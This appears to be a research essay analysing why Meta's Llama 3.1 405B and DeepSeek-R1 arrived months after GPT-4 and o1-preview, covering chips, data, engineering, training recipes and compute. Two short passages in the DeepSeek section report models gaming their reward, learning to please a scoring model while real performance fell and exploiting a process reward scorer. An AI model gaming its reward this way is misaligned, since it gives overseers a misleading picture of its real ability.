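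A year later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, though they concede this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited the 2025 estimates only for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour, and left such bottlenecks out of its own model.

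The answer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A team can learn a lot with little compute when small runs predict large ones well. Meta chose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model using trial runs that each took less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute. But if an idea works only at large scale, a team with a small cluster may be unable to test it properly and may wrongly conclude that it fails.

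### Making up for a worse recipe with more compute

More compute can also make up for a less efficient method. Cunningham and colleagues model a system's capability as depending on the product of training compute and the efficiency of the method. In their model, a developer whose method is half as efficient as the leader's can reach the same capability with twice the compute.

Estimates of how fast methods improve can be used to roughly convert months of missing knowledge into extra compute. Excluding one for small models, the reviewed estimates range from 2.5 times a year for pre-training at frontier scale to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. At those rates, a method that is 8 months out of date needs about 1.8 to 4.6 times as much compute as a current one.

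Suppose the invented developer has its chips from the first day, but its method is 8 months behind the leader's. It could wait 8 months for its researchers to catch up, spend 4 months on training and testing, and release in month 12. Or it could start at once with the old method. If the old method needs 1.8 times as much compute, training and testing take a little over 7 months on the same cluster, and the developer releases well before month 12. If it needs 4.6 times as much, they take more than 18 months, and waiting is faster. So 8 months of missing knowledge may delay a follower with enough chips by little more than 3 months or by the full 8, depending on how much compute the new method saves.

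The product rule uses a single exchange rate, which is misleading if new methods bring larger gains at the frontier's scale than in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they do (2.5 times a year against 1.5). The rule also assumes that the old method can reach the target given enough compute. That is plausible when the new method is a better data mix or learning rate, but much less so when the capability depends on a kind of training the follower hasn't thought of.

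Better knowledge may not make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI doubts that copying the leaders' innovations could offset a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their models.

### Evidence that would identify the binding constraint

Construction analysts can reconstruct a project's history from records kept during the work. The Society of Construction Law wants contractors to update their programme of work at least once a month, with the actual start and finish of each task, and to save every version. Developers of open models rarely publish such records, so outsiders have to infer the order of events from other evidence, most of which has more than one possible explanation.

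The project's start date matters most, because a missing input can't delay a project that doesn't exist yet. If a developer began work six months after the closed model came out, those six months should be attributed to the late decision to start, regardless of the developer's chip supply during that time. A late start can still be a knowledge problem if managers didn't believe the result was achievable. Minutes or memos from the time would help distinguish this from a lack of interest.

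Idle or diverted hardware is strong evidence against a chip shortage. If a company had enough suitable chips but used them to rank advertisements, it was held back by its priorities. This depends on whether the chips were suitable, since a large training run needs thousands of them in one place with fast connections between them. A cluster that ran at full capacity while finished plans waited would be evidence of a shortage.

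Experiment logs can show what a team was still trying to find out. Kyutai's records were detailed enough for López-Rauhut and colleagues to plot how many chips were in use and how many runs were under way for every half hour of the project. A long series of failed runs on available chips suggests that the team lacked the recipe. If the runs failed because of software bugs or broken chips, the problem was instead engineering capacity or know-how. If small runs succeeded early and nothing larger followed for months, the team was probably waiting for hardware.

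Staff accounts can fill the gaps, especially about why something happened. The questions that Cunningham and colleagues propose for managers could be adapted slightly to ask how much sooner they would have released the model with twice the chips, or with the leader's recipe. The answers need some caution, because people remember their own bottleneck best and an executive lobbying against export controls has a reason to blame a shortage of chips.

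Even accurate dates can mislead, because people adjust their pace to the slowest part of a project. Researchers who know that the chips won't arrive until month 12 have little reason to finish in month 8, and may spend the extra time on refinements. The record would then show twelve months of research and twelve months of waiting for chips, even though the research could have been finished in eight. A successful small-scale test from well before the chips arrived would be good evidence that the method was ready and the team was waiting for hardware.

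## Why did Llama 3.1 405B arrive sixteen months after GPT-4?

Meta probably began training Llama 3.1 405B nine to twelve months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Training, post-training and testing took up the rest of the sixteen months. Most of the delay therefore came before training began, when Meta lacked a firm goal, a large enough dataset and a working cluster of new chips.

| Date | Months after GPT-4 | Event |
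|---|---|---|
| 2022 | before | Meta orders billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips |
| October 2022 | −5 | Meta's research cluster has 6,080 A100 chips |
| February 2023 | −1 | Meta publishes Llama 1 and sets up a generative AI team |
| 14 March 2023 | 0 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | 2 | The research cluster reaches 16,000 A100s |
| July 2023 | 4 | Meta releases Llama 2 |
| October 2023 | 7 | Meta's head of generative AI names GPT-4 as the goal |
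| 12 March 2024 | 12 | Meta discloses two clusters of 24,576 H100s, with Llama 3 in training |
| April 2024 | 13 | Meta releases the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models |
| 23 July 2024 | 16 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B |

Meta has not published when the 405B run began, but it was probably under way by 12 March 2024. In an engineering post that day, Meta described the two H100 clusters and said it was training Llama 3 on the one with an Ethernet-based network. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta used that type of network for the 405B model and a different type for the smaller ones.

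Meta put the model's total computing time at 30.84 million chip-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. If the run took 78 days and was in progress on 12 March 2024, it started between 25 December 2023 and 12 March, and ended between 12 March and 29 May. That leaves eight to nineteen weeks for the work between pre-training and release. The run may have started slightly earlier, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of the training.

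### Did Meta have enough chips?

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. The usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based partly on a rumour that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Running at 35% of their theoretical peak speed, that many A100s would take 85 days to do that much computation, a plausible length for a training run. If the estimate is right, Meta used 1.9 times as much compute to train the 405B model.

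Meta's main research cluster, the Research SuperCluster, was running 6,080 A100s by October 2022 and gained another 9,920 in May 2023, according to the supercomputing trade publication The Next Platform. The table below gives the days of uninterrupted training that each set of chips would need, assuming 35% utilisation for the two larger A100 clusters and about 40% for the H100s.

| Chips | GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The 405B model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
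|---|---|---|
| 2,048 A100s (used for Llama 1, at 49%) | 730 days | 1,390 days |
| 6,080 A100s (early 2023) | 350 days | 660 days |
| 16,000 A100s (from May 2023) | 130 days | 250 days |
| 16,384 H100s (early 2024) | 35 days | 67 days |

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates the 49% in the first row from the speed Meta reported. A cluster of 16,000 A100s, eight times as large, would probably have been less efficient, so 35% is a cautious guess.

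On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta's research cluster would have needed almost a year to match GPT-4's training compute. Two months later, in May 2023, it would have needed a little over four months. From then on, Meta had enough chips in one place to attempt a model of GPT-4's scale, at least in theory.

In practice it would have been difficult, because a run on all 16,000 chips would have left no spares to replace broken ones and stopped everyone else's research, including work on computer vision, speech and image generation. For the 405B model, Meta used only about two-thirds of a 24,576-chip cluster. If it had also kept a third of the A100s free, matching GPT-4's total training compute would have taken about 200 days.

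Suppose Meta had nevertheless started such a run on 1 June 2023 with all 16,000 chips and a dataset ready. It would have finished pre-training in early October. If post-training and testing took another eight to nineteen weeks, the release would have come between early December 2023 and mid-February 2024, five to seven and a half months before the actual date.

This assumes that Meta could have matched GPT-4 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Meta had needed the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it later used, pre-training would have lasted until February 2024, and the release would have come only one to four months earlier than it did.

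### What Meta used its chips for

Meta's early Llama models used only a small part of its hardware. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reports that its largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days to train on 2,048 A100s. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports 3.3 million A100-hours for pre-training four models between January and July 2023, which is equivalent to running about 760 chips continuously for six months. Meta's completed research cluster could have done all of that pre-training in nine days.

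Those hours leave out experiments and post-training, so the Llama team must have used more chips. Still, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would take about 51 million A100-hours at 35% utilisation, fifteen times as many as the whole Llama 2 family used.

Meta also had many chips outside the research cluster. The Next Platform's admittedly rough guess is that the company owned about 76,000 A100s in total. Those outside the cluster were probably mostly serving Meta's main business. In February 2023 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that "basically all of our AI capacity" was going towards advertising, feeds and Reels, its short-video format (Reuters, *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI*, 2023).

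It is unclear how many of these other A100s Meta could have used for one large model. Some of the production clusters used the cheaper Ethernet network, which by July 2023 Touvron and colleagues could confirm worked with up to 2,000 chips, but not with more. Chips spread over many such clusters would have been far less useful for a GPT-4-sized run than the same number in one building.

Meta was short of modern hardware largely because of its own earlier choices. Reuters, citing an internal memo and interviews with 12 people, reported that until 2022 the company ran most of its AI work on ordinary processors and planned to use a chip of its own design. In 2022 it cancelled that chip's wide rollout and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips instead. Management also dated the AI build-out to 2022 on the company's February 2023 earnings call, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Meta's Bizarre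 AI Infrastructure Choice*.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that Meta bought H100s in 2022 because Reels needed more chips to train its recommendation models. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had seen GPT-4 when Meta placed those orders, so Meta was not trying to match it. By the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Meta was already in the queue for chips. If it had placed its first large order then, the 405B model would probably have come out later.

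Meta also needed data centres that could house the chips. Reuters reported that the new data centres required liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity of the old design, and that Meta paused or cancelled planned construction at four sites while it redesigned them. A company spokesperson said in April 2023 that the paused work would resume later that year.

Meta probably received plenty of H100s in 2023. The research firm Omdia estimated its allocation for the year at 150,000, according to The Next Platform, and the 405B run used about a ninth of that. Nobody outside the company knows how many had arrived by the summer, or when the first 24,576-chip cluster could run a large job, so the cluster may have been ready well before the training run or only just in time for it.

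### When did Meta decide to build a model like GPT-4?

Meta's late decision to prioritize generative AI products explains at least part of the wait. Four sources told Reuters that the decision came only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Zuckerberg announced a new generative AI team in February 2023, and in April two people familiar with the team said its work on a foundation model was at an early stage. Meta's spokesperson disputed that the company had come late to the field, saying that several teams had been building generative products for more than a year.

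Meta was not trying to match GPT-4 with its first two Llama models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues designed the original Llama to perform as well as possible for a given running cost, so they trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text. They emphasised that the 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single chip. Llama 2, which Meta released four months after GPT-4, used about a twenty-fourth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. It solved 56.8% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 92.0% for GPT-4, and its developers acknowledged that a large gap remained.

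The clearest evidence that Meta had committed to matching GPT-4 is an email from a copyright lawsuit. In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, wrote to the Llama researcher Hugo Touvron that the goal "needs to be GPT4" and that Meta had to learn how to build frontier models, according to The Verge's *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI*.

The email gives the latest possible date for the decision. Al-Dahle may have been repeating a goal that managers had agreed on months earlier, and Meta must have planned the large clusters before the email, though not necessarily for this model. The decision could have come between March and October 2023, up to seven months after GPT-4's release.

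A shortage of money probably had nothing to do with the delay, because Meta could have afforded the training run at any time in 2023. Although Meta was laying off staff in late 2022 and early 2023, its capital spending was about $4 billion a quarter higher than before the overhaul, nearly double the 2021 level. The run's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost $46 million to $93 million at $1.50 to $3 each, the range that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. Buying the chips for one 24,576-chip cluster would have cost about $600 million at The Next Platform's implied price of $25,000 each.

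### Was the dataset ready?

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the 2 trillion that Touvron, Martin and colleagues report for Llama 2 (the Llama 3 paper gives 1.8 trillion). To train a model of GPT-4's scale, Meta needed far more text than it had used for Llama 2.

Meta's own scaling experiments suggest how much more. They gave an optimum of 16.55 trillion tokens for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the optimum growing as compute to the power 0.53. For GPT-4's estimated compute the same relation gives

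16.55 × (2 / 3.8)^0.53 ≈ 11.8 trillion tokens,

or about six times Llama 2's corpus. To spend that compute on only 2 trillion tokens, Meta would have needed a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, or would have had to show a smaller model the same text many times. Either would have wasted much of the compute. The June 2023 run imagined above would therefore have been a poor use of the A100s unless Meta had started enlarging its dataset well before GPT-4 came out.

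Much of the necessary text was free to download. For Llama 1, Meta had used five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, all from 2017 to 2020. Separating good pages from bad ones was harder. The Llama 3 team gave its quality requirements to Llama 2's chat model, used the model to rate a sample of web documents against them, and then trained a small, fast classifier on those ratings to score the rest. The team built its filters for code and mathematics in a similar way.

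The team therefore could not have finished this filtering, at least in the form it used, much before it had a good version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The main corpus contains knowledge up to the end of 2023, which is consistent with a dataset that was ready around the new year. But the team could have prepared most of it earlier and added recent pages later, and it did add newer web data during the training run.

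Books were a legal problem as well as a technical one. In an email from the lawsuit, quoted by The Verge, a Meta product director called LibGen, a pirate library, essential for reaching state-of-the-art scores. The director wrote that the generative AI team had permission to use it for Llama 3 after the question was escalated to "MZ", presumably Zuckerberg. In April 2023 a Meta researcher was still unsure whether the company could use its own network to download pirated files. Meta has argued that training on copyrighted books is fair use.

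The Verge also repeats a New York Times report that a Meta executive blamed the gap with ChatGPT on "literally just data volume". This is evidence that people inside Meta saw data as the main obstacle, but an executive who wanted permission to use more books had a reason to put it strongly. The remark was about ChatGPT rather than GPT-4.

### Could Meta's engineers run a job that large?

Meta trained Llama 1 on 2,048 chips and the 405B model on up to 16,384, and training is much more fragile at that scale. The chips work in step, so when one fails, the whole job may have to restart. During 54 days of the 405B run, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades, but the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

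The team kept useful training going for over 90% of the 54 days, so the average interruption stopped it for less than 17 minutes. If each unexpected failure had stopped it for an hour, the team would have lost more than 17 days. Software handled all but three of the failures without significant manual work.

The team managed this by making the job faster to start and to save its progress, so that each restart lost little work. It also changed the software that passes data between chips so that it recorded every exchange, which made a stalled chip easier to find. Some chips kept working but ran slowly, and one slow chip could hold up thousands of others. To find such chips, the engineers built a tool that picked out the most suspicious exchanges for them to inspect.

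The cluster needed tuning before it was useful. Meta reported in a March 2024 post that its large clusters performed poorly at first. Communication between chips ran at anywhere from 10% to 90% of the available bandwidth, while small clusters exceeded 90% straight away. Engineers fixed this by changing how the scheduler placed jobs and how the network routed traffic. Meta doesn't say how long this took. It could have taken a few weeks or several months, and it could have overlapped with preparing the dataset.

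The team also avoided some engineering problems by choosing simple methods. It used a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, instead of a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. A mixture of experts usually needs less compute for the same quality, but the team judged a dense model more stable to train. It also avoided the more complex reinforcement learning methods in post-training. During pre-training, the model's error rarely spiked, and the team never had to intervene to correct instability.

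### Did Meta need to learn a secret?

After the release, some observers argued that the 405B model proved there had been no secret to find. It matched GPT-4 with a standard Transformer architecture, hardly changed from Llama 1 and 2, and its developers credit the improvement mainly to better data and greater scale. On this view, any competent team with the same chips and data could have done the same, so Meta must have spent the sixteen months on something other than discovering OpenAI's methods. Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, an interview with one of Meta's managers, also emphasizes scale, though it mentions refined post-training too.

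The argument shows that a developer could match GPT-4 without an unusual architecture, but OpenAI may still have had valuable secrets, because Meta used nearly twice as much compute. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at least sixteen months before Meta's run began. If the compute estimate is right, Meta's method in 2024 was less efficient than OpenAI's in 2022, and Meta compensated by using more compute.

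Part of that inefficiency was deliberate. According to long-standing rumours, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a design the Llama team knew about and decided against. But that design would have been more useful to a team with less computing power. Halving the compute saves about a month on 16,384 H100s, but it would have saved four months on the 16,000 A100s that Meta had in 2023.

The argument also relies on hindsight, since a recipe that looked plain in July 2024 may not have been obvious in March 2023. Meta learned some of it from its own earlier models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues found that Llama 2 was still improving when it reached 2 trillion tokens, which suggested that much longer training would pay off. The rest took a long series of experiments:

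- The team predicted scores on one benchmark from the same small models that it used to choose the 405B model's size. The forecast turned out only slightly too low.
- It tried different mixtures of data on small models and settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.
- It tested ways of cleaning web pages. Removing any line that appeared too often also threw away some good text, but the resulting models were better. Markdown formatting turned out to be harmful, so the team stripped it out.
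- To judge a small new dataset, it took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and continued training on 40 billion tokens, with the new data making up 30% of them.
- It worked out how to split the model among thousands of chips, and built software to predict the memory use and speed of each arrangement.
- It compared post-training methods and found that one called direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, needed less compute than a common reinforcement learning method and made the model follow instructions better. It then went through six rounds of post-training, collecting new human judgements each time.

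Some of these results mattered less than they might seem to. DeepMind had published a rule of thumb in 2022 that implied about 20 training tokens per parameter. For Meta's compute budget, that gives a model of roughly 560 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, which is a much larger model and much less text than Meta's own curve suggested. But Meta's team found that performance hardly changes near the optimum when the budget is large, so using the published rule might have made the model only slightly worse.

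The scaling experiments also didn't have to wait for the new clusters. The largest used 10²² FLOP, which the 2,048 A100s that trained Llama 1 could have performed in under nine hours. Meta could have run these experiments in early 2023 if its new data had been ready to test.

Other questions were harder to settle on small models. When the team used practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of an 8-billion-parameter model's training, its scores on those benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4%. The 405B model's scores barely changed. A team that had run only small experiments would have overestimated the value of that data, so some of the know-how could only come from working at full scale.

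### How many months did each cause account for?

The ranges below are estimates of how much sooner Meta would have released the 405B model, or another model as good as GPT-4, without each obstacle. They are all inferences, because Meta has not published a schedule for the project.

| Cause | Months saved by removing it alone | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Late commitment, including the use of chips for other work | 1 to 7½ | A run on the 16,000 A100s from June 2023, with the dataset started early enough |
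| Chips and data centres | 0 to 5 | The run began two to five months after the October 2023 email, and the cluster may have been the last thing to be ready |
| Data | 0 to 5 | The same two to five months, if the dataset was the last thing to be ready |
| Engineering | ¼ to 1 | About a week of lost time during the run, plus a guess for tuning the network |
| Funding | 0 | Meta was already spending far more than the run cost |
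| Missing knowledge | 0 to 3 | Up to one month from needing half the compute, and up to two from faster post-training |

Removing every obstacle would have saved 9½ to 12 months. Meta spent the remaining 4½ to 7 months training and testing the model once it had what it needed.

The months for chips and for data overlap, so they can't be added. The late commitment also affects both, since a team with a firm goal in March 2023 could have started on the dataset immediately and requested the first H100s to arrive.

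The estimate for missing knowledge is low partly because Meta was late for other reasons. If Meta had committed to the goal in March 2023 and trained on its A100s, being less efficient than OpenAI would have delayed it by about four months. Meta's managers might also have set the goal sooner if OpenAI had disclosed how much compute and data GPT-4 took. In that case, some of the months in the first row should count as missing knowledge. Meta's public documents and the unsealed emails don't show whether the managers were waiting for that information or were busy with advertising and Reels.

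## Why did DeepSeek-R1 follow o1-preview within about four months?

DeepSeek already had most of what it needed when OpenAI released o1-preview, and it could look for the rest with little compute. Within 69 days, it had put a reasoning model on its website that it said matched o1-preview in mathematics. It released an open-weight model 61 days later, and seems to have spent that time applying the method to a larger base model and making the result more usable.

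| Date | Time after o1-preview | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | −7 months | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm |
| July 2024 | −2 months | The training text of DeepSeek's next base model, V3-Base, ends here |
| 5 September 2024 | −7 days | DeepSeek releases V2.5, with 236 billion parameters |
| 12 September 2024 | 0 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | 69 days | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview online but keeps its parameters |
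| 25–26 December 2024 | 104–105 days | DeepSeek posts V3-Base's parameters, then announces V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 days | DeepSeek releases R1 |

The dates for V2.5 and R1-Lite-Preview come from DeepSeek's own release notes (2024). Willison noticed V3-Base's files before DeepSeek announced the model (*deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*).

### What DeepSeek had before September 2024

Seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek researchers published GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm they later used to train R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* credits researcher Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, but doesn't give a date for the introduction of those rewards.

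The base model was also well advanced when OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024. One of them, multi-head latent attention, was introduced with V2 in mid-2024. It shrinks the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes, which is useful for very long answers. V3-Base's training text ends in July 2024, so DeepSeek had probably collected most of it before o1-preview's release.

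It is less clear whether DeepSeek had begun training models to reason at length before o1-preview. DeepSeek describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, but its wording could mean either that the experiment came before o1-preview or only that Alibaba's model did. The second reading is more likely. DeepSeek said it wanted to make sure the base model had never seen another model's chains of thought, and few people would have worried about that before such chains were common. DeepSeek also tested the trained model on the 2025 AIME, held in February 2025, although it could have trained the model earlier.

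### What o1-preview gave away

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1-preview using reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and reported that the model performed better when it thought for longer. It also published a few complete examples of the chains of thought that it hid from users. In these examples, the model noticed mistakes, backtracked and tried another approach, so a competitor could see what successful training should produce.

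OpenAI kept the method itself secret. It didn't explain whether the reward depended on each step or only on the final answer, or whether the model searched through alternative lines of reasoning as a chess program does. It also didn't disclose whether training had to begin with worked examples written by people, how large the base model was, or how much compute the training took.

*DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), a newsletter post by a researcher working on similar training, describes what outsiders knew just before R1. Reasoning models had no founding paper, and outsiders had to rely on blog posts that might mislead them. OpenAI was rumoured to have used reinforcement learning without worked examples, but it was unclear how that could work. Attempts to copy o1 had by then largely moved away from explicit search.

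### How DeepSeek trained R1

GRPO compares each attempt at a question with the rest of its group, which gives the attempt its advantage, *A*. The training software then adjusts the parameters to raise

min(*p* × *A*, clip(*p*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × drift.

Here *p* is the probability of the attempt under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps *p* between the two limits, so one good attempt can't change the model too much. Drift measures how different the model has become from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift.

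DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which left the model fairly free to change. It set ε to 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, so a good attempt could become 11 times as probable before the cap applied. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the cap applies at 1.2 times. DeepSeek found that a low cap cut off the training signal for many tokens and made the model worse, while a high one could make training unstable. OpenAI's announcement contained nothing this detailed.

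PPO, the usual alternative to GRPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is hard when the model may reverse its reasoning a page later. GRPO saves memory and compute by omitting this network. But in DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning, which suggests that GRPO wasn't essential. Interconnects likewise describes the rewards and the data as crucial and many of the algorithm's details as interchangeable.

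DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps, the first of which produced a separate model, R1-Zero.

1. **R1-Zero.** DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, with no worked solutions. The rewards for a correct answer and for the right format counted equally. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against test cases. Training lasted 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. By the end R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.
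2. **A readable start.** DeepSeek collected thousands of correct R1-Zero answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples, which left it with an AIME score of only 59.0%. Another round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language, brought the score up to 74.0%.
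3. **A broader training set.** The improved model produced several answers to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on the mixture. The AIME score was now 78.1%.
4. **Final reinforcement learning.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek used only problems that have checkable answers. In the last 400 it added general requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety. It kept that part short because with longer training on such scores the model learned to please the scoring model while its real performance fell. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

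The last three steps added less than two percentage points in mathematics, but they raised R1's rating on the programming site Codeforces from 1444 to 2029 and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, from 24.7% to 87.6%. So the first step alone would have passed o1-preview's 44.6% on the AIME, but it probably would not have matched o1-preview as a product.

The model's habits changed during the first stage without anyone demonstrating the new ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent until about training step 4,000 and surged after step 8,000. A team that stopped a trial after a few hundred steps, a normal length at the time according to Interconnects, would have missed most of this.

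### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek's failed approaches show what it didn't know. One was the process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution. OpenAI researchers had published promising results with it in 2023, and DeepSeek had used step-by-step rewards itself in the paper that introduced GRPO. With R1, DeepSeek ran into three problems. It was hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge automatically whether a step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer took more compute. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers.

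DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo. The search broke an answer into parts, explored many continuations of each and used a second network to score how promising they were. But a language model has far more possible continuations than a chess or Go player has moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train the second network to score continuations well enough, so repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model.

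Many outsiders would have started with these same two methods, since both had a strong record in published research. OpenAI could have saved DeepSeek the effort with one sentence, such as "we reward only the final answer and use no search". (DeepSeek doesn't claim that either method is hopeless, only that it couldn't make them work at scale.)

Small base models were another obstacle. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A team that had tried only small models could easily have concluded that the approach was wrong.

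The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment complicates that account. Reinforcement learning gave the model an AIME score of 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Perhaps it succeeded because Alibaba had specialised the base model in mathematics. The threshold may depend on the base model's skill at the task as well as its size.

DeepSeek says these failures came early in the project but gives no dates. The successful 32-billion-parameter trial probably took place after o1-preview's release, because it used Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba released a week later. The 230-billion-parameter model had been available since the spring.

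### How much compute did the training take?

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips (a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips) for about 198 hours. The later stages of R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is

101,000 + 41,000 + 5,000 = 147,000 chip-hours,

which 512 chips deliver in 12 days. This is about 9% of the 130-day lag. At $2 per chip-hour it costs $294,000, a figure DeepSeek first disclosed when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of its paper in September 2025.

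Before that disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the main stage of reinforcement learning. Its biggest uncertainty was the number of attempts per step. It assumed 65,536, following DeepSeek's earlier work, and the true number was 512. If we keep Epoch AI's other assumptions, including an average answer of 4,000 tokens, its formula now gives

10,400 steps × 512 attempts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

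about a hundredth of the original estimate. (V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.) The cost fell much less than that because the chips worked inefficiently. On these numbers, an hour of reinforcement learning performed only about a twentieth as many operations per chip as an hour of V3's pre-training. OpenAI has never published a comparable figure for o1, so nobody outside the company knows whether DeepSeek's training was unusually cheap.

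The 147,000 chip-hours don't include the trials. DeepSeek first experimented on older A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and scaled up once the results looked promising, but it doesn't report how many chips or days this took. Open projects that have published such figures give a rough guide. In each post-training stage of Olmo 3, development took at least ten times as many chip-hours as the final run. If DeepSeek spent ten times 147,000 hours within the 130 days, it used about 470 H800s continuously, or around 1,400 A100s if one H800 is as fast as three A100s. At the ratio Kyutai recorded for its unfamiliar speech model, it would have needed about 5,600.

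DeepSeek started with 10,000 A100s, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. It therefore had enough chips to run the experiments in either case, though at the higher ratio they would have used more than half of them.

### Was DeepSeek waiting for its base model?

Pre-training V3-Base took much more compute than teaching it to reason. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took 2.66 million H800-hours (about 55 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips), which is 18 times R1's total. Its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was still small by other developers' standards, at less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making R1's reinforcement learning work was in having a good, cheap and fast base model.

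DeepSeek hasn't published the dates of V3-Base's training run, but the data cutoff and the release date limit them. If the run began no earlier than July 2024, it ended no earlier than late August. If it ended just before DeepSeek posted the parameters on 25 December, it began around the end of October. So when o1-preview came out, DeepSeek may have already finished training V3-Base or not yet started.

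DeepSeek could have finished V3-Base just before it appeared and still released R1 when it did. The 26 days between V3-Base's appearance and R1's release were enough for 12 days of training and two weeks of preparing data and testing. But V3-Base was probably ready at least a week or two before Christmas, since DeepSeek needed some time to turn it into the V3 chat model.

R1-Lite-Preview is evidence that DeepSeek's method was ready before R1 was. DeepSeek (2024) announced on 20 November that the model matched o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems, and promised open-source models soon. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from that month, reported that its base model was smaller than V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. So by late November DeepSeek had a working method but had not yet released a model that applied it to V3-Base.

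A smaller base model than V3-Base seems to have been enough to match o1-preview in mathematics, but not in broader ability. DeepSeek later applied pure reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME, slightly above o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored only 55.0%, against 71.5% for R1. R1 also scored far above o1-preview on the AIME and matched the full o1, which scored 79.2%. DeepSeek may have waited for V3-Base because it wanted a better model than o1-preview.

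DeepSeek was already developing V3, its next base model, for other reasons when o1-preview came out on 12 September. Similarly, Meta had ordered chips for Reels before it knew it wanted a rival to GPT-4. If DeepSeek had only begun collecting data for a new base model on that date, R1 would have come out months later.

### Money and chips

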